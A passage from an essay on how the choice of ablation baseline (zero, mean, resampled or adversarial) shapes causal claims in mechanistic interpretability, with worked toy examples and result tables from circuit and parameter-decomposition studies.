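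Both sides of the exchange are therefore modest pluralists. The reader derives the ablation from a question, while Miller and colleagues work out which question a given ablation answers. The order matters in practice because a researcher who picks the ablation first may learn only later that it answered a different question than intended.

The exchange also shows that the question must be stated precisely. Miller and colleagues had recommended ablating with zeros to find an IOI circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and with means to find one with that decision taken as given. A comment pointed out that means over web text would remove the decision too, and the author conceded that the wording was imprecise. "From scratch" is also ambiguous. In GPT-2, moving a constant out of an attention head changes the result of zeroing the head, so anyone asking what it takes to rebuild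 a behaviour from scratch has to specify whether such constants are already provided.

The reader also doubted that anyone would want mean ablation except as a cheap approximation to resampling, and suggested that both approximate the average output over all possible replacements. That is a precise question, and we can answer it for the component that outputs 4 or 6:

| Next layer computes | Average output over replacements | Output with the mean | Output with one resampled value |
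|---|---|---|---|
| a − 5 | 0 | 0 | −1 or 1 |
| (a − 5)² | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the first readout, a single run with the mean gives the right answer, but a single run with a resampled value does not. For the second, the mean gives the wrong answer no matter how many runs we do. The question determines what to measure, but the best way to measure it also depends on the network.

### Pluralists and realists

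*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explicitly defends modest pluralism. It holds that a neural network has no single correct explanation, because the appropriate kind depends on one's purposes. But it also holds that finding the best explanation is an objective problem once researchers define the explanatory task by fixing the causal questions to answer, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error.

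Causal questions about a circuit concern what the network would output if everything outside the circuit were different, so the replacement rule is part of the task. Even when the task is fixed, several circuits can fit equally well, in which case the paper recommends reporting all of them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues take a similar position in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). They want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating and the interventions they allow. If ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, they count this as an effect "for the chosen ablation", not as proof that the behaviour has a unique location. But their formula for whether a group of components is necessary sets them to zero, which is only one way to remove them.

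They argue more generally that what people can discover about a model depends on how they can interact with it. Looking at two iron filings or weighing them won't reveal that one is magnetised, but holding a magnet near them will. Similarly, resampling cannot show that X-Proportion uses positions, but zero ablation can.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as a search for explanations that are, among other things, causal and "ontic", meaning that they refer to what is really there rather than to a convenient fiction. This realist aim is compatible with pluralism, because a property can be real even if only a particular test reveals it. A realist can treat the whole response function as a fact about the network and each effect as a true comparison between two of its points.

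The realist disagrees with the pluralist only in claiming that one of these comparisons gives the component's real effect, or that one circuit is the real circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lets realists keep the idea of a true algorithm but argues that they still need evidence that singles it out.

### Claims that seem to need no contrast

One objection to the first premise is that some causal claims don't describe a difference between two particular outputs. For example, "Some change to this component would change the output" is true or false even if nobody names an alternative. Pluralists can accept this, because the claim doesn't include an effect size.

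A critic could try to measure the size of an effect without a baseline by taking the largest difference that switching between any two values makes. This still requires a set of permitted values.

| Permitted values of a | Largest difference for a − 5 | Largest difference for (a − 5)² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Anything from 4 to 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Anything from 0 to 10 | 10 | 25 |

If every number is permitted, both differences are infinite. Choosing the set raises the same problem as choosing the baseline.

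The choice of baseline sometimes makes no practical difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how a language model learns from examples to add one too many, so that 1 + 1 makes 3. Ablating a group of attention heads reduced its accuracy on the altered sums to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary sums to 100%. The figures were the same whether the ablation used zeros, means from ordinary addition prompts, or replacements chosen separately for each prompt. One can therefore say that the model needs these heads to add the extra one without specifying which of the three baselines was used.

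Woodward's interventionism supplies the claim that some change matters, but it has also inspired an objection to the third premise. *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, an unsigned guide to testing circuits, uses it to rank resampling above mean ablation, and mean ablation above zero ablation, for two main reasons. First, an intervention should affect the output only through the component, and zeroing might break this rule by disturbing the network's normalisation. Second, the causal relationship should hold across many interventions, a property called invariance, and resampling tries many values.

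Neither reason establishes the ranking. Zeroing a head changes the scale of everything else in the residual stream, but only because the head's output has changed, so the disturbance still passes through the component. Invariance is a property of the relationship between the component and the output. The rule (a − 5)² holds for every value of a, so it is fully invariant. Yet for the component that outputs 4 or 6, zero ablation changes the result from 1 to 25, while resampling leaves it at 1. The guide treats such disagreement between methods as a violation of invariance, though it acknowledges that its measure of disagreement cannot show which method is correct.

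### Training history as the missing alternative

The second premise might be false if training determines what a network's activations should be compared with. Training adapted each component to a particular range of inputs, so perhaps the values it took on those inputs are its proper alternatives. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* discusses a strict test that fits this idea, in which a node is irrelevant only if setting it to any value it had in pretraining doesn't affect the behavior being studied.

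But many networks have more than one training distribution. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in a proof. Some were first trained on 5 billion tokens of proofs that needed only one rule, then trained with reinforcement learning only on proofs that combined several. The two stages had no tasks in common, so a component's average over the first could differ greatly from its average over the second, and both stages are part of the training history.

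Choosing a single training distribution would not determine the baseline, because means, resampled values and optimal constants can all come from the same distribution and still give different effects. Training itself doesn't determine the baseline either, because each step compares the network with versions whose weights are slightly different, not with a version that lacks the head.

The training distribution can still be a sensible default when someone asks how a component contributes to the network's usual behaviour. But it isn't privileged for an engineer who wants to delete the component, or for someone who wants to know why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John".

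### Choosing the baseline that flatters a result

If several baselines are legitimate, a researcher could try them all and publish the best result. In the IOI retest, Miller and colleagues tested either whole heads or connections, used either means or resampled values, and either specified token positions or left them unspecified. Someone who wanted to promote the circuit could easily run all eight combinations and report only the score closest to 100%.

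Modest pluralism rules out most of these designs, because a test has to match the claim. The original researchers described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so Miller and colleagues argue that a test of it should ablate connections at those positions. Two of the eight designs do this, differing only in the replacement value. They are not the designs that make the circuit look good, since their median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think there is often no clearly correct choice between the remaining options, so the researcher then has to make the claim more precise.

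*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its framework can't stop researchers from choosing a task that favours their preferred explanation. The framework requires them to report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. This gives little protection against a researcher who tries several baselines and reports only the one that supports their explanation.

According to the same paper, if at least one allowed explanation answers every causal question perfectly, removing questions can never reduce the number of perfect explanations and may increase it. In X-Proportion, for example, circuits with and without the position connection both reproduce the outputs perfectly when resampling is the only test, but adding zero ablation rules out the circuit without the connection. Dropping every unflattering baseline therefore makes the favoured explanation easier to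 defend, but also leaves more rival explanations that fit just as well.

Researchers can make a result look stronger without changing the baseline. Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The two sets overlapped heavily when they broke ties between scores by a fixed rule, but much less when they broke them at random. Stating the contrast would not have revealed that the overlap depended on how ties were broken.

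### Comparing results from different baselines

The last objection is practical. If one laboratory reports effects relative to zero and another relative to the mean, it may be impossible to say whose component matters more. Researchers would then be unable to combine results in interpretability.

For a single component, either laboratory can convert its result by running the network once more on each input with the other baseline. Sometimes it can predict the result without another run, because Ahmad and colleagues placed every replacement value on a scale of doses. As the dose went from 1 (the main neuron's normal value) to −1 (its value on the opposite statement), the contributions of most of the later neurons and directions they tested changed almost linearly. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses with a median error of 9% of each contribution's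 range.

Suppose a later neuron contributes −2 to the verdict at a dose of 1 and +1 at a dose of −1. The line through these two points gives a contribution of −0.5 − 1.5λ at dose λ. If another laboratory's ablation amounts to a dose of 0.4, the neuron's contribution should be −1.1. The method fails beyond a dose of −1, where the responses level off, and zero ablation can easily fall in that region.

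Circuit results are harder to convert, because using different replacement values for everything outside the circuit requires a new experiment. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps each set of heads fixed and measures its effect under removal and under patching in two directions, without assuming that one circuit will be correct for all three. A shared convention also works, as when Mueller and colleagues fixed the altered prompts in their benchmark.

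The objection has some force for readers of two finished papers, who usually can't rerun either experiment. But the problem is worse when papers don't state their alternatives at all. Joshi and colleagues complain that words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

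Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, compare interpretability with econometrics, where researchers still argue about what identifies a cause but are expected to state the assumptions behind a causal claim. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. They also found none in another 30 papers, but that count means little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu want authors to disclose their assumptions and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed. If a result depends on a baseline, readers would then know which comparison the authors had made and whether it could be relevant to their own question.

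## Agreement across baselines, worst-case tests and how to report results

A researcher who worries that a result depends on its baseline can repeat the test with other baselines. They can then report whether a few standard rules agree, the average effect over many baselines, or the largest effect that any baseline in a stated set produces.

The three summaries can differ even for the component that outputs 4 or 6 and feeds the readout (a − 5)². The readout is 1 on every real input, so replacing the component's output with a constant c gives a squared change of (1 − (c − 5)²)².

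| Summary | Constants from 4 to 6 | Constants from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at 4 and at 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average effect, with all constants equally likely | 0.53 | 109 |
| Largest effect | 1 | 576 |

Always inserting 4, always inserting 6 and resampling all give an effect of zero, but this doesn't show what inserting 5 would do. The average effect depends on how likely each constant is, and it can be small even when a rare constant has a severe effect. Only the largest effect guarantees a limit on how severe the effect can be, and only for the permitted constants.

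The right way to summarize effects across baselines depends on the claim. One large effect is enough to show that the output depends on the component in some way, which refutes a claim that the component is irrelevant. Small effects can't prove irrelevance, however many there are, because that claim covers every permitted replacement. Optimal ablation instead minimizes the effect, because it is meant to measure how well the network could do without the component's information.

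### Repeating a study with other rules

Several papers from 2026 repeat their main tests under other replacement rules. To find GPT-2 small's backup heads on the IOI task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablates each candidate head once in the intact model and once after removing the three main copying heads. It then ranks the candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grows. The table compares this ranking's scores with those of a ranking from the intact model alone. A score of 0.5 again means chance.

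| Replacement | Ranking by growth in effect | Ranking by effect in the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.941 | 0.603 |
| Mean | 0.974 | 0.753 |
| Resample | 0.961 | 0.691 |
| Normal draw with matching mean and spread | 0.963 | 0.699 |

Ranking by growth was better under all four rules, though its lead varied from 0.22 to 0.34. The growth score may be stable because it is a difference. Each head gets the same replacement value in both runs, so any damage that the value does regardless of the copying heads should largely cancel. The means and random values all came from the same 96 IOI prompts, so this check did not test other reference distributions.

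*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whole circuits with two baselines, on six tasks and five models. Its main tests used zeros, and a rerun used means over altered prompts at each token position. To measure how specific a circuit is to its task, it compared the drop in accuracy on that task from ablating the task's own circuit with the drop from ablating other tasks' circuits. The table gives the difference in percentage points. The paper found its circuits with EAP-IG and RelP, two gradient-based methods that estimate the effect of paired-prompt patching.

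| Circuit made of | Search method | Difference with zeros | Difference with means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main contrast held. Circuits of neurons are fairly specific to their tasks, and circuits of heads and blocks are not. But the size of the difference sometimes changed considerably. For the RelP neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 17.9 points to 29.3.

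The paper also found that neuron circuits vary greatly from prompt to prompt. This finding concerns which neurons the search selects. The rerun used a new baseline only in the later ablations, so it could not have changed the finding.

For circuits of heads and blocks, the search method mattered much more than the choice between zero and mean ablation. With zeros, the models lost 56% more of their original accuracy after ablating an EAP-IG circuit than after ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, compared with 11% more for a RelP circuit. With means, the differences were 59% for EAP-IG and 14% for RelP.

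### Influence that survives and thresholds that don't

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tried a longer list of rules. Its prompts contain 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by a choice between two words. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifts Pythia-410M's preference between the words. For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, a search selected up to 12 heads that seemed responsible for the shift.

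The paper gives each set of heads two scores. The removal score is the share of the shift that disappears when the heads are ablated, and the recovery score measures how closely patching them from prompts with the other count reproduces it. A set passes if it scores at least 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery. Keeping the heads fixed, the paper then tested eight combinations of ablation and patching rules. These were the lowest scores:

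| Order of the symbols | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Every set kept a substantial influence under every rule, but none passed both thresholds under all of them. In the paper's original experiments, which ablated with zeros and patched with means, three of the four orderings passed. The comparison is rough because those experiments used lower numerical precision and separate settings. Still, it is much safer to conclude that these heads influence the preference than that they pass the test.

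The eight combinations also amount to fewer than eight separate tests, because the removal score depends only on the ablation rule and the recovery score only on the patching rule. The list contains three ablation rules and five patching rules.

A change of baseline can reverse a comparison when most of the attention heads are ablated. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit of attention heads that two Llama models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text. They planned to train only those heads on four related languages with little data. To check their choice, they compared the circuit with three control sets of the same size. The table gives averages over the five languages, as percentages of the full model's accuracy, for the circuit and for the best control set in each case.

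| Model | Test | Circuit, means | Best control, means | Circuit, zeros | Best control, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Accuracy lost when the set is ablated | 37.3 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| 1B | Accuracy kept when all other heads are ablated | 89.1 | 62.0 | 56.7 | 54.6 |
| 3B | Accuracy lost when the set is ablated | 29.9 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| 3B | Accuracy kept when all other heads are ablated | 90.9 | 62.2 | 64.0 | 69.9 |

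Ablating the circuit did the most damage under both baselines. But when Nur'aini and colleagues kept only the selected heads in the 3B model and zeroed the rest, a control set performed better than the circuit. The control heads had relevance scores near zero, and ablating them reduced the model's accuracy by only 5.6%.

Nur'aini and colleagues treat the damage from ablating the circuit as the more informative test. This is reasonable because the rest of the network still receives mostly real values, but the test also favours their circuit. They had pruned the circuit using scores calculated with means, so some decline under zeros was to be expected.

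Agreement between two rules is stronger evidence when they insert different values. If a component's mean activation is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same experiment. In all four studies, the researchers also chose the alternative rules themselves, and none of them searched for a replacement that would overturn their result.

### Ablating discarded parts at random

Some researchers build a much larger range of ablations into the method that finds a network's parts. Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the incoming activation and produces output along one direction.

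Small trained networks predict how important each subcomponent is on the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. If the predictions are right, the network's output should stay almost the same for every combination of r values. There are infinitely many combinations, so training draws r at random and penalises changes in the output. It also penalises high values of g, because otherwise the method could keep the output unchanged by marking every subcomponent as important.

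This test is stricter than removing all the discarded parts together. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only the first lowers it by 3. With independent random masks, the average squared change is 1.5, which pushes the method toward marking both parts as important.

Random masks can still miss damaging combinations when there are many parts. Suppose 500 discarded parts each add 0.01 to a logit and another 500 subtract 0.01. Under random masks, the changes mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.09. Removing only the 500 parts that raise the logit lowers it by 5, but a random draw would almost never come close to that combination.

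### Letting an adversary choose

An adversary here is an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging ablation. A reader of Drori's replication had suggested using one to choose some of the ablations when testing circuits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) added one to parameter decomposition. At each step, this adversary adjusts the masks in the direction that most increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and masked networks' predictions.

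They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 had an importance above zero at any one token position. With random masks, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, roughly what the original model had achieved after 27% of its training compute. The adversary did far more damage when it had more steps:

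| Steps of optimisation | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to adversarial ablation with about 20 steps and not at all robust with 160 or more. They add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, so its value there is only a lower bound on the worst case. A claim of robustness to adversarial ablation therefore means little unless it includes the number of steps.

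An adversary can also search over prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) lists the pairs of original and altered prompts on which a circuit does worst. In one prompt from the Python documentation task, the function had the arguments "url", "model", "found" and "count", and the documentation had already covered the first two. The full model's top answer was "found", but the circuit's was "url". The circuit also repeated the first documented argument in another of the worst cases. An average over all prompts could easily hide such failures.

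### Why the adversary needs limits

An adversary that could insert any value would make almost every component count as important. The test is informative only if the adversary has limits, and Bushnaq and colleagues impose several:

- It can weaken a subcomponent only as far as its predicted importance allows, so it cannot touch one with g = 1.
- It can't strengthen a subcomponent or reverse its sign, because masks never exceed 1 or fall below 0.
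- In the test above, it had to use the same r values for all 128 texts in the batch.

Each limit excludes some replacements, so together the limits determine which baselines are allowed. In this method, the allowed set depends partly on the decomposition, because a higher predicted importance leaves the adversary a smaller range of replacements. A small worst-case effect is therefore impressive only if few subcomponents have high predicted importance.

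Zero also has a special role, because the masks only allow contributions between the subcomponent's actual contribution and zero. The method should therefore always mark a subcomponent as important if it supplies a constant that later layers rely on, whereas mean ablation would leave that constant in place.

The component that outputs 4 or 6 feeds (a − 5)². An adversary that can multiply the output by any number from 0 to 1 can choose 0 and produce the effect of 576, but one that can choose only between 4 and 6 cannot change the readout. Which of these limits to use in a worst-case test still depends on the researcher's question.

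### What to report

A measured effect has a clear meaning only if the report gives enough detail for a reader to reconstruct the comparison.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Component | Which part was changed, and at what point in the calculation |
| Positions | The token positions at which its activation was replaced |
| Replacement rule | The formula for the new value. For random rules, also the number of draws and whether components were drawn together. For an adversary, its limits and number of steps |
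| Reference distribution | The inputs that supplied the replacement values, and those over which the effect was averaged |
| Direction | Whether the experiment inserted altered values into an original run or original values into an altered run, and whether it ablated the component or everything else |
| Metric | The output that was scored, and how the scores were combined |
| Question | What the comparison was meant to find out |

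Positions and metrics are easy to leave out of a report, but either can change the conclusion. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, the selected heads accounted for most of the shift in preference when the intervention was at the final token, but less than 6% when it was at the positions of the symbols. The same heads passed both thresholds in only 6% of 1,024 cases, which combined 256 random pairs of answer words with each of the four orderings.

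The same paper is a good model for reporting replacement values. It specifies whether the values came from separate prompts or from the test prompts' own counterparts, and it repeats each random rule 12 times. When it resamples several heads, it states whether it drew all their values from one prompt or drew each head's value separately.

Researchers should also list every rule they tried, including those that gave a different answer. When Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, they got scores ranging from below zero to above 100%, and a reader who saw only one score could not have inferred the others.

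### One vague claim made precise

Consider the claim "head H matters for the task". Suppose that, at the final token, H outputs 4 when a sentence has a singular subject and 6 when it has a plural one, and that the two are equally common. The next layer computes (a − 5)² from this output. The vague claim could mean either of the following:

| Item | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Output of head H | Output of head H |
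| Positions | Final token | Final token |
| Replacement rule | H's output on another prompt, drawn at random | Zero |
| Reference distribution | The task's prompts, for both the replacement values and the average | The task's prompts, for the average only |
| Direction | Insert the new value into the original run | Insert the new value into the original run |
| Metric | Mean squared change in the next layer's output | Mean squared change in the next layer's output |
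| Question | Does the next layer use the difference between H's normal outputs? | Would the next layer's output change if H contributed nothing? |
| Claim | The effect is greater than zero | The effect is greater than zero |
| Result | 0, so the claim is false | 576, so the claim is true |

"Head H matters" would mislead someone looking for the part of the network that uses the subject's number if the author meant the second claim, and "head H does not matter" would mislead an engineer deciding whether to delete H if the author meant the first.

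If the next layer computed a − 5 instead, the effects would be 2 and 26. Both claims would be true, so the vague sentence would be correct on either reading, but it would still leave out that one effect is thirteen times the other.
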